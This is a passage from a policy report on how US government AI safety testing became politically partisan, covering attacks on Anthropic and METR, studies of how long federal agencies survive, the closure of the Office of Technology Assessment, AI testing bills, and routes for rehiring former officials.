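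The same Axios article does contain the clearest link between the departures and the hostility. It reports that the White House and its allies think Anthropic employs too many "Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians". This wording is the reporters', not the memo's, and no official is on record using it. The description also covers many people who never held a government post. Some months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump for an even simpler reason, that Amodei was "a little too weird".

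The campaign doesn't seem to have convinced the public. Forlini observes that hostility to AI grew after the campaign began. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) lists newspaper attacks on a "wacky cult" and an "AI Doomsday Cartel", but also quotes Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, saying the movement was growing again after several bad years. He has an interest in saying so, though he could point to attendance at a recent conference.

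Trump's own hostility to Amodei was short-lived. The blogger thezvi reports in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* that Trump called Amodei "fantastic" when speaking to reporters after the two had dinner in late September. thezvi expected the relationship to flip several more times within a year. Anthropic presumably still employed some of the former Biden officials who had worked there at the time of the memo, so Trump's opinion depended more on how he was getting on with Amodei than on who worked for Anthropic.

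### Auditors instead of METR

The administration's allies also tried to change who checks the AI companies' work. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do, has been one of the main outside evaluators. In September Sacks wrote that it was too close to Anthropic to count as independent. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced that it would set up an external evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture. This account comes from World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post report. Sacks then argued on his podcast that professional auditors, not nongovernmental organizations, should oversee AI.

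The White House has not made his view a rule. In the voluntary accord Trump presented on 29 September, companies agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", a phrase that would cover either kind of organization. But Trump soon put both Sacks and Michael on his new Super Intelligence Force, so people who distrust the nonprofits now have more influence over how officials interpret that phrase.

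Sacks was reasonable to question evaluators' independence, since they need access to a company's models and often know its staff well. But an audit firm that depends on a company's fees has a similar conflict of interest. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist who worked on AI policy for Biden, asked who would pay the evaluators. So independence alone doesn't explain why Sacks preferred auditors. Audit firms have experience with formal standards and legal liability, and he may have trusted them more because they don't come from the effective altruist community.

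The dispute has little to do with former officials. Sacks complained about METR's ties to a company, and none of the twelve officials traced at the start of this report went to work there. World Journal reports that Brad Carson, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the attack as an attempt to smear anyone who wanted meaningful regulation. His group lobbies for such regulation, but the range of targets supports his view. By October the targets included a company, a charity and a philosophical movement, which share opinions about AI risk but do not all have former Biden staff.

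### Other explanations

The table lists the main complaints in order. The last column records whether the complaint, as reported, concerned officials who had taken new jobs.

| Date | Who complained | Object of the complaint | Former officials' jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | House Science Committee leaders of both parties | Grants without competition, weak research | No |
| March 2024 | NIST staff, according to unnamed sources | Christiano's ties to effective altruism | No |
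| July 2024 | Republican Party | Left-wing ideas in Biden's AI order | No |
| March 2025 | NIST under Trump | "Ideological bias" | No |
| October 2025 | Sacks | Anthropic's use of fear to win regulation | No |
| October 2025 | Krishnan | The safety lobby's alliance with the left | No |
| March 2026 | Sacks | Biden's AI staff at Anthropic | Yes |
| April 2026 | White House, according to the Post | Burns's time at Anthropic | No |
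| September 2026 | Defense Department, Michael, the memo's author | Effective altruism | No |
| September 2026 | White House and allies, in Axios' summary | "Biden-era liberals" at Anthropic | Yes |
| September 2026 | Sacks | METR's closeness to Anthropic | No |

Only two of the eleven complaints concern the departures, and both are about a single company. People don't always give their real reasons in public, so the influence of the departures could be larger. But Sacks showed in March 2026 that Trump's allies were willing to use this argument. If the departures had been their main reason, they would probably have mentioned them more often.

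The presidents' own positions explain more of the sequence. The political scientist Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators split more along party lines when the president had taken a position on an issue, even on subjects such as science and space, which don't naturally divide liberals from conservatives. On her account, Biden made AI safety more partisan just by signing an order about it, because that gave Republicans something of his to oppose. Trump's attacks then gave them a reason to keep opposing it.

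The dates fit this explanation well. Republicans attacked the order while Biden was still president, and the campaign against effective altruism began as Trump was rejecting calls for a slowdown. Neither the attacks nor the campaign followed a wave of departures.

But even Trump's own advisers do not all share his position. In May 2026, after a last-minute call from Sacks, he scrapped a planned order that would have subjected AI models to an extended government review. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that this upset both Wiles and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system. The three advisers disagreed about whether the government should test the models, even though they worked with the same president and could read the same news about former Biden officials.

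Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon best explains the Burns case and the timing of Sacks's post about Biden staff. It can't explain Krishnan's accusation, which came months earlier. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes another fight with the administration in June, which took Anthropic's models offline, and attributes both fights partly to personal dislike. A White House official insisted that the two fights were unrelated. With so many grievances against the company, it is hard to tell how much its hiring added.

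Campaign money probably contributed to the partisan coding later. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, an article hostile to effective altruism, reports that Anthropic ranked first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign committee for 2025–26 and second among contributors to that of Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Companies can't give their own money to federal candidates, so these gifts presumably came from employees or a political committee. Because they went to both parties, they are poor evidence that Anthropic favors one. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action came in early 2026, too late to have caused the accusations of 2025.

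The Stanford Review also argues that effective altruists coordinated the public calls for an AI slowdown, citing in part shared funders and past jobs. For example, it connects Steven Adler, who helps lead a group that supported an open letter from AI company employees, to the movement through a previous employer and a political donation. Links this loose can connect almost anyone, as the study of 527 groups found. But the article shows how hostile observers infer people's politics from their jobs, and a former official's new employer would give them one more link.

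The departures probably made Trump's team more hostile to Anthropic and gave Sacks a good line of attack. They did not start the partisan coding of AI safety, and on this evidence they were not its main cause.

### Climate change and the British institute

Public opinion on climate change suggests that well-known politicians matter more than experts' careers. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2021) examined decades of American news coverage and polling. It found that messages from Democratic politicians were common in the coverage and that Republican voters became more skeptical in response. Many Republicans seem to have learned which side to take from where leading Democrats stood.

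If AI follows the same pattern, Barack Obama could do more to make the subject partisan than any number of former testing officials, because most voters have heard of him and will never hear of officials like Elizabeth Kelly. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that he urged Democrats at a fundraiser in September 2026 to put AI at the center of their agenda. Hillary Clinton, whom most voters also know, said the next day that AI was becoming too dangerous for partisanship to paralyze Washington, but a Republican viewer might remember the speaker better than the message.

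Britain's experience suggests that an AI testing office created by one party won't necessarily look partisan to the other. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as its American counterpart. Labour kept the institute after winning power in July 2024. The new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but didn't treat its staff as Conservatives.

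The British case can't show whether departures caused the partisan coding of AI safety in America. The institute did not lose its staff to organizations aligned with the opposition, which is consistent with the causal claim, but it also never faced a prime minister who called AI risk a hoax. Either difference could explain why it stayed out of party politics. British civil servants also normally keep their jobs when the government changes, so fewer people are looking for work when their next employer would attract the most suspicion.

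### Republicans who still want testing

Partisan coding has spread less among Republicans outside the White House than the campaign of September 2026 might suggest. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports a similar finding by the Democratic pollster David Shor, that 64% of voters considered it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If the electorate was evenly split between the parties, more than a quarter of Republicans must have given Shor that answer, even if every Democrat did.

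Shor also reported that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI, even after his questions mentioned the risk from China. He didn't give figures for each party, so the gap between them could still be wide. Voters ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about the same as crime, so Republican voters who are worried about AI may not punish a politician who ignores it. Polls about the danger of AI also don't show whom these voters would trust to measure it.

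Some Republican politicians have acted on the concern. In September 2026 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was drafting legislation with Democrats against the most catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed placing independent government auditors inside AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Obernolte had signed both the critical letter of December 2023 and the request for more money two months later, so he seems to have kept his view of government testing despite the departures and what Sacks and Krishnan said about them.

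On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that CAISI, the testing office, had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). A Republican senator was thus still asking about the office's test results the year after its first director joined Anthropic.

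## Whether partisan coding makes a bipartisan restoration harder

Republicans like Budd can keep asking for test results, but their interest alone won't keep a testing office open. To last, an office needs annual funding from Congress and a law setting out its duties. To get and keep these, it must win votes from both parties or survive when its opponents take power. Partisan coding would make both harder, because Republicans would be less willing to vote for an office they associated with Democrats, and a Republican president would be quicker to cut it. Anything a supportive government restored might then be lost when that government left power.

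The argument assumes that a law protects an office, that governments cut agencies because of how they are perceived, and that distrust of experts changes votes in Congress. The last assumption has the least evidence.

### How long agencies last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created since 1946, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. He gives the proportion as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Both figures contradict the common belief that federal agencies last forever.

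Lewis counted an agency as terminated only if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed together. The AI testing office has changed its name twice, but it remains part of NIST and has kept most of its duties, so by his definition it has not been terminated.

He then estimated what affects the hazard rate, the probability that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. In his model, the rate is about two-thirds higher (*e*^0.52 ≈ 1.68) when the president belongs to a different party from the president who was in office when the agency began, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 135%. Agencies that Congress created by law have about half the rate of those created by executive action (*e*^−0.73 ≈ 0.48).

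The table applies these estimates to a hypothetical office and shows its chance of surviving a four-year term. An office created by executive action is assumed to have a 4% chance of closing each year under a friendly president.

| How the office began | Friendly president | President of the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Executive action | 85% | 76% |
| Law | 92% | 87% |

On these numbers, an office backed by a law is slightly safer under a hostile president than an office without one under a friendly president. That is a good reason to seek a law even if the politics look bad. But Lewis compared agencies that already existed, and Congress probably passed laws for those that already had wide support, so some of the apparent protection may come from that support rather than from the law.

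Lewis also found that agencies were about twice as likely to close when one party held both the presidency and Congress. The AI Safety Institute was especially vulnerable in 2025 because it had begun by executive action under a Democrat and Republicans now controlled both. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 should make the office somewhat safer even if the new Congress passes nothing.

Programs inside an agency face similar risks. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congresses were more likely to end, restructure or cut a program when their party makeup differed greatly from that of the Congress that enacted it. A testing office could therefore survive a change of power and still lose much of its budget.

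Both studies measure which party held power, not how politicians saw the agency or its staff. They support the claim that opponents endanger an office, but they can't show that partisan coding adds to the danger. One could test that by comparing offices that the same president created, some with partisan reputations and some without, to see which closed sooner.

Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, offer an explanation that depends less on party. Creating an agency is risky because it may defy politicians or do its work badly, and closing one is hard to undo. Politicians therefore have reason to learn about an agency before they end it. If this is right, a record of useful tests could protect the AI office whoever founded it, but the office has stopped publishing the reports that Congress could learn from.

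### Laws that did not protect an office

Lewis's data end in 1997, and events in 2025 give reason to doubt that a law still protects an agency as well as it did then. The clearest case is the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which distributed foreign aid. Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding* describes how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, closed the agency without asking Congress to repeal the law behind it. The team fired the staff, cut off their computer access and took down the sign on the building. The White House pandemic office, created by a 2022 law, also lost its staff.

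The Minority Business Development Agency is a closer comparison because, like the AI testing office, it belongs to the Department of Commerce. Congress wrote it into law in 2021 in an infrastructure act that members of both parties supported. Baehler reports in a policy brief that the agency still shrank by 51% in 2025, and lists it among those cut especially deeply because they seemed hostile to Trump's agenda.

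This case supports the argument about partisan coding better than Lewis's averages do. Congress had authorized the agency in a law passed with Republican votes, but the agency's subject had become a target of Trump's campaign against diversity programs. Republican votes for an AI testing law in 2027 might likewise do little to protect AI testing if a later president regarded it as the other party's cause.

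Courts can slow such cuts. In May 2025, Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, barred the administration from further widespread layoffs, though the Supreme Court lifted her order in July. Even if the staff lose their jobs, an office created by law still exists for the next president to restaff. That makes a later restoration quicker, but there may be nobody testing the models until then.

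### How observers rate an agency's politics

*Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (Richardson, Clinton and Lewis 2018) provides the best measure of how people in government see agencies. It uses a 2014 survey of federal executives, most of them career officials with long experience. The executives rated whether an agency's policy views tended to "slant liberal, slant conservative, or neither" under presidents of both parties. They rated the agencies they worked with most, along with the budget and personnel offices, which served as common reference points. Those who answered online also rated a few randomly chosen agencies.

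Two executives can see an agency the same way and still give it different scores, because one of them uses the extremes of the scale more freely. The researchers allowed for this with a model in which executive *j* gives agency *i* a score of about

*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the agency's position, *a*ⱼ is how far the executive leans toward one end of the scale, and *b*ⱼ is how much she spreads out her scores. The model also gives extra weight to people who had worked with the agency. It produced scores for 165 agencies, with negative numbers for liberal ones and positive numbers for conservative ones.

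The scores below come from the appendix by Richardson and colleagues. Under the model, the true score has a 95% probability of lying within the range.

| Agency | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | −1.51 | −1.78 to −1.25 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | −1.35 | −1.65 to −1.05 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | −1.08 | −1.38 to −0.80 |
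| Department of Commerce | −0.13 | −0.36 to 0.10 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 0.01 | −0.40 to 0.49 |
| Department of Defense | 1.88 | 1.69 to 2.08 |

The executives surveyed placed NIST almost exactly midway between liberal and conservative, so the government put its AI testers in one of the least partisan places it had. But the survey predates the testing office by nine years, and the office could look quite different politically from the rest of NIST. The executives rated the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which studies the climate, far more liberal than the Department of Commerce as a whole, though it belongs to that department, as NIST does.

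The scores have a correlation of 0.88 with those that experts outside government had given the same agencies, but only 0.48 with a measure based on employees' political donations. Only 24% of the executives invited to take the survey responded, and executives may not see agencies as members of Congress do. Richardson and colleagues therefore present the scores as a measure of perceptions, which are what matter for studying partisan coding, and don't claim to reveal an agency's true ideology.

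Survey respondents also rated how skilled each agency's workforce was, and skill had little relation to ideology. The National Institutes of Health, for example, looked both liberal and highly skilled. A conservative who needed its expertise might have to accept its liberal lean, and some Republicans could make the same compromise over AI testing.

### The layoffs of 2025

In February 2025 Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, compared these scores with a list of agencies where DOGE had made layoffs. Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* (2025) reproduces his analysis for 118 agencies. Agencies that scored one point more liberal were 21 percentage points more likely to have had layoffs, after accounting for staff and budget. Staff size made no clear difference, and doubling an agency's budget raised the probability by about four percentage points.

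If the AI testing office came to look as liberal as the CDC did in 2014, instead of as neutral as NIST, its predicted probability of layoffs would rise by about 29 percentage points. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured how liberal or conservative the office looks, and the pattern comes from one administration's first month.

Bonica drew a much stronger conclusion. ZME Science's *Ideological purge* quotes him as saying that the firings had "nothing to do with 'efficiency'" and were a direct push to weaken agencies perceived as liberal. His figures are consistent with that, but they don't rule out other motives. A president who wants less environmental regulation has a reason to shrink the Environmental Protection Agency even if he believes all its staff are Republicans. The survey asked about policy views, so its scores can't separate dislike of an agency's work from distrust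 of its staff.

Bonica's measure of layoffs was also crude. It counted an agency that dismissed ten people the same as one that dismissed a thousand, and most departures were not layoffs. According to official figures that Baehler cites, only 24,000 of the 322,000 people who left the federal government in 2025 did so involuntarily. The rest include people who accepted offers to resign, some of whom surely felt pressured to leave.

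The larger cuts seem to fit his pattern in at least one case. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which the executives placed on the conservative side, lost about 30,000 positions in 2025. That was about 6% of its jobs, while the civilian workforce as a whole shrank by about 10%. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calls the overall cut the largest in a single year for more than 75 years, excluding temporary census workers.

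Conservatives can reply that the liberal reputation is deserved. The America First Policy Institute's *95% of Career Federal Employees Who Email about Politics at Work* reports that among career employees who expressed political views in the work emails the institute obtained, nearly all expressed liberal ones. People who discuss politics in work emails are an unusual group, so the figure is weak evidence about their colleagues. But even an accurate reputation would invite cuts, so this reply doesn't weaken the claim that reputation matters.

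The AI Safety Institute doesn't fit the pattern neatly. It belonged to an agency with a neutral score, yet the administration reportedly included its staff in the mass dismissals of February 2025, perhaps only because they were new and easy to fire.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) suggests that a closed office can stay closed for a long time. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. Its founders tried to keep it out of party politics by giving it a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. In 1995, after Republicans won both chambers for the first time in 40 years, Congress stopped funding it.

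Some Republicans had long distrusted the office. Early critics saw it as a platform for Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat who had chaired its board. In 1984 the office published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter doubted that Ronald Reagan's plan for a space-based missile defense could work. Republicans who supported the plan could easily take the paper as an attack on the president, even if Carter had the physics right.

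But the new majority had other reasons to close OTA. Republicans had promised to shrink Congress's own staff, and an office that cost about $20 million a year was an easy cut that few voters would notice. Members of both parties also complained that its reports arrived too late to be useful in debates. Not all Republicans distrusted the office, and Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York, led the effort to save it.

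It is harder to blame Republicans for OTA staying closed afterwards. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so reopening OTA would take only money. Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010 and did not reopen it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for it in 2019, but Congress didn't provide the money. By then the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had taken on some of the same work, so members could get advice on technology there. OTA also no longer had staff to argue for it or recent reports for supporters to cite.

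OTA's partisan reputation probably helped make it a target, but it explains little about why the office has stayed closed for three decades. If the AI testing office closed, a friendly Congress might likewise never consider reopening it urgent enough to act. Keeping the office open, even in a weakened form, may therefore matter more to supporters of testing than improving its reputation.

The OTA case also shows a weakness in Lewis's method. The party in power when an agency is created can be a poor guide to who will later want to close it. OTA began under a Republican president, Richard Nixon, so Lewis's measure treats Bill Clinton, a Democrat, as the unfriendly president in 1995, but the hostility came from Republicans in Congress.

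### Bills on AI testing

Congress came fairly close to writing the AI Safety Institute into law before the institute's first officials left. In April 2024, the Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have made the institute permanent. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July. The House Science Committee approved its own bill for a testing center that autumn, but neither bill reached a floor vote before the session ended in January 2025.

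The officials still worked for the government at the time, so their later jobs can't explain that failure. Most bills fail this way, including popular ones. The 2024 election may also have persuaded some Republicans to wait for a president of their own party.

Republicans continued to sponsor bills on testing after the departures. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most advanced models to a testing program at the Department of Energy. Hawley may have chosen that department because he distrusted the Commerce office, even though he supported testing. He could equally have chosen it because its national laboratories already handle secret work on nuclear weapons.

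A bill introduced in 2026 by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would place government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for shutting down AI agents in an emergency, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper doubted that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, would allow a vote on it. Johnson will lose control of the schedule when Democrats take over the House in January 2027, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill because unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress.

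These sponsors are good evidence that some Republicans still support testing, but weaker evidence about the rest of the party, since one senator can sponsor a bill that nearly all his colleagues oppose. If partisan coding reduces Republican votes, successive versions of the same bill should attract fewer Republican cosponsors. However, the bills since 2024 would do things too different to allow a fair comparison.

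### What Congress can do in 2027 and 2028

A Democratic majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without any Republican votes, but passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then the president's signature. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted.

| Period | Action | Support needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
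| 2027–28 | Hearings and subpoenas | A majority in one chamber | They can't create or staff an office |
| 2027–28 | A separate law on testing | Usually 60 senators, and Trump | Trump may veto it |
| 2027–28 | Money and duties in a yearly spending bill | Usually 60 senators, and Trump | The administration may leave posts empty |
| 2027–28 | A law over Trump's veto | Two-thirds of each chamber | Many Republicans must defy him |
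| From January 2029 | Executive action by a new president | The president alone | The next president can reverse it |
| From January 2029 | A law under a new president | Usually 60 senators, and the president | Opponents may later repeal it or cut its funding |

The spending bill looks like the most promising route before 2029. A president can't veto one item in a bill, so Trump would have to reject the funding for whole departments to stop $10 million for AI testing. Congress could also use the bill to require the office to publish its evaluations. The annual defense bill could carry a permanent mandate in the same way. Trump would still control the office, and the treatment of USAID suggests that Congress can do little if an administration refuses to run an agency.

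Trump's opposition isn't certain. He dismissed the danger of AI as a hoax in September 2026, but later that month he presented a voluntary accord that allows for outside evaluation of AI companies. The testing office's name also now contains his preferred term, "Super Intelligence". A bill making this office permanent, unlike one restoring Biden's institute, could let him claim the office as his own achievement, and might make Republicans less likely to see it as a Democratic project.

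Republicans could draw conflicting lessons from the election. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is wary of AI regulation, reports that voters who considered AI and data centers a major factor were more likely to choose Democrats. In Ohio, 55% of voters considered them a major factor. This could strengthen the link between AI and the Democratic Party, but data centers raise local questions about land and electricity that have little to do with testing models for weapons risks. In an October poll the institute cites, fewer than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

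Republicans might also decide that they had been on the wrong side of the issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes saying that her party's message on AI had "really turned off voters". A Republican who agreed with her would have a reason to support testing, whatever he thought of the people doing it. Fear of losing an election can therefore win back some of the votes that an office may lose because of partisan coding.

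Democrats' behavior could matter as much. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need "to plant new forests", and Representative Greg Casar wanted the House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Hearings in that spirit could reveal why the testing office stopped publishing. But they could also persuade Republicans, whose votes Democrats need to restore the office, that AI oversight is a weapon against Trump and his donors.

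The Cato Institute expects divided government to stall broad AI rules but leave room for agreement on narrower subjects. A small office that runs voluntary tests is closer to a narrow subject than the auditors and kill switch in the Trahan–Obernolte bill. Supporters of testing may have to choose in 2027 between a modest law that Trump might sign and a stronger one that must wait for his successor.

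### Waiting for one party to control everything

Some Democrats may prefer to wait for 2029, when they could hold the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Major policies have passed on one party's votes and lasted. No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, in 2010. A Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017 failed in the Senate by one vote.

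When Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, millions of people had insurance through the law and would have noticed losing it. An AI testing office serves few people directly, and most voters would never learn that it had closed. The clean energy tax credits in Biden's 2022 climate law are a discouraging example. They also passed without Republican votes, and a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of them in 2025, even though they had brought investment to many Republican districts.

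Waiting also depends on a result that Democrats rarely achieve. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee found that congressional majorities often fail to enact their own priorities, and usually have considerable support from the minority party when they succeed. Even with full control in 2029, Democrats would probably need some Republican senators to write the testing office's duties into law. Budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority, but the rules largely limit them to taxes and spending. Democrats could use one to fund the office for several years, but probably not to give it a detailed mandate.

 

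Lewis's estimates suggest that an office Democrats created alone in 2029 would be in most danger when Republicans next controlled the whole government, which could not happen before January 2033. By then it would need defenders outside the Democratic Party, most likely the companies that use its tests and the banks that fear AI-led cyberattacks. Dozens of companies and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress in 2024 to make the institute permanent, but Congress let the bills expire.

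## Whether an aligned employer makes rehiring quicker

A president can hire most officials without asking Congress, so a sympathetic one could begin rehiring AI testers in January 2029, whether or not the bills had passed. Some former officials would have spent the intervening years at organizations close to the new president's party, and they would probably return faster than colleagues who had gone elsewhere.

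An incoming president has about 4,000 political posts to fill and little time to search. A former official at an aligned organization is easy to find, because the people hiring have probably read her reports or worked with her. If several colleagues moved there together, they can return as a team that already knows how to divide the work. She also took the job while the party was out of power, so the new team has less reason to doubt her loyalty than a stranger's.

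These advantages shorten the search for people but not the legal steps required before the person chosen can start work. Those steps vary widely by type of post.

### The routes back

| Route | What it requires | Effect of an aligned employer |
|---|---|---|
| Political (noncareer) appointment | White House approval | Helps |
| Reinstatement of career staff | An earlier permanent federal job, often a recent one | Legally irrelevant, and favoritism can backfire |
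| Temporary expert hiring | A specialized skill and a short-term need | Mostly irrelevant, unless it creates a financial conflict |
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | A current job at a university, a state or local government, or an eligible nonprofit | Helps staff of eligible nonprofits |
| Senate confirmation | A nomination and a majority vote | Can harm |

Political appointment is the quickest route, but appointees can be dismissed just as quickly. The White House doesn't have to advertise these posts, and it can openly ask whether a candidate supports the president. The director of the AI testing office has not needed a Senate vote either, so the Commerce Department could appoint Collin Burns in April 2026 and dismiss him within days.

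Reinstatement lets former career civil servants return to permanent posts without competing against the public. People who completed three years of service can generally use it at any time, but those with less must generally do so within three years of leaving. For example, an AISI engineer who lost a permanent post in February 2025 while on probation would lose her eligibility in February 2028, eleven months before the next president takes office. Elham Tabassi served far longer and has no such deadline. The law forbids managers to consider party when they fill career posts, so working for an aligned employer shouldn't help either woman return.

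Agencies can also hire experts for up to a year, or for occasional days over a longer period, if Congress has authorized it. An expert may be able to keep her outside job, but ethics law generally bars her from official work that would affect her employer's finances. Someone still employed by Anthropic could not normally test Anthropic's models for the government, because she would have a financial interest in the result. This restriction applies regardless of the politics of the company's staff.

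The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows staff loans of up to two years, which an agency can extend to four. An employer's legal form matters more than its politics for this route, because companies can't use it. Ben Buchanan could in principle return on loan from Johns Hopkins University, but Elizabeth Kelly could not do so from Anthropic.

Senate confirmation gives the other party a chance to use a nominee's past against her, but her own party can also block her. Trump withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination to run the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 2026 after Republican support wavered, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. The senators' doubts concerned an abortion drug and vaping policy, not a former employer. Trump then made Sara Brenner acting commissioner, which needs no Senate vote, but an acting commissioner can typically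 serve for only 210 days, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*.

### Beth Cameron and the pandemic office

Beth Cameron is the best example of a quick return to government. She was senior director for global health security and biodefense on Barack Obama's National Security Council (NSC) staff. She then became a vice president at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, according to NTI's *Beth Cameron, PhD*. The Trump administration cut her former NSC post in 2018. In January 2021, before Joe Biden took office, his transition team announced that it would restore the post and reappoint her.

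NTI is only weakly aligned with Democrats. One of its founders, Sam Nunn, was a Democratic senator, but the group doesn't campaign, and much of its work continues a program that Nunn created with a Republican, Richard Lugar. Cameron's volunteer work for Biden's transition, mentioned in City A.M.'s *Biden names national security official to oversee global health security*, was a stronger tie, but she could have done it while working for almost any employer. She had also already held the job that Biden wanted to fill, so his team would hardly have needed her NTI position to know who she was.

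Cameron held the post from the start of the administration until the spring of 2022, when Raj Panjabi of the US Agency for International Development replaced her (The Hill's *Top health official to depart White House*). That June, Brown University School of Public Health's *National Security Council and White House Pandemic Preparedness Leader to Join Brown* (2022) announced her next job. This second departure came under a Democratic president, so a hostile government was not the reason for her move to Brown.

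That December, Congress tried to make White House pandemic work more permanent by creating a separate Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) to advise the president and coordinate the agencies. Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, had written the bill. Congress passed it as part of a $1.7 trillion spending package, by 225 votes to 201 in the House and 68 to 29 in the Senate, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. Those votes are weak evidence of how many Republicans wanted the office, because members could have supported or opposed the package for many other reasons.

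The law made hiring easy. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* says the president appoints the director, and it does not mention Senate confirmation. The director may appoint up to 25 employees, hire consultants and borrow staff from other agencies. A president who wanted Cameron's old colleagues back could have used several of these routes at once.

Congress didn't give OPPR its own budget. Paul Friedrichs, its first director, estimated that doing everything the law required would cost about $6.8 million, but the office never received that money. Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* reports that its staff were on loan from other organizations, which kept paying them. Borrowing staff let OPPR start work without waiting for an appropriation, but it also meant that nearly everyone had another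 job to return to when the White House lost interest.

The White House lost interest in OPPR when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The office once had about 20 staff, by Goodman's account, and by March it had one. Trump's order on the structure of the NSC still gave the office's director a seat on the council. He had said during the campaign that he would probably disband the office because it was expensive and pandemics were hard to predict. Those reasons are objections to the office's work and give no sign that he thought of its staff as Democrats.

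Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, joined the White House in the first weeks of the new term. Several news outlets reported that he would run OPPR, but according to Think Global Health, he instead led the NSC's biosecurity team, the successor to Cameron's. When he resigned in July 2025, both OPPR and the biosecurity team were empty. The president had full control over the NSC team, whereas Congress had created OPPR by law, but the law did not keep OPPR staffed.

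The administration partly reversed itself a year later. In early July 2026 it put Brenner in charge of OPPR, on loan from the health department, and returned Rachel Idowu, a career epidemiologist at the CDC, to the NSC. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* quotes a former White House official who complained that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". Another former official thought the administration had wanted someone it could trust, and Brenner had publicly aligned herself with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

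The appointments of Brenner and Idowu show that a president can fill expert posts quickly from inside the government, without an outside employer. Their loans are also easy to end. Brenner became acting head of the FDA on 30 November 2026, and the announcement named no one to take over OPPR. An undated KFF tracker, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, lists her as OPPR's director.

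Some of the Biden team's work remained in government after its jobs ended. Staff had written a playbook for responding to outbreaks and transferred it to the NSC as OPPR was closing. A former official told NOTUS that the new team had probably pulled out the playbook but might not be following it. Friedrichs never managed to meet Parker to hand over the work in person. An AI testing office that expects to lose its staff could also leave good written instructions, although a test designed for the models of 2024 would become outdated sooner than a plan for bird flu.

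### Seth Frotman and the consumer bureau

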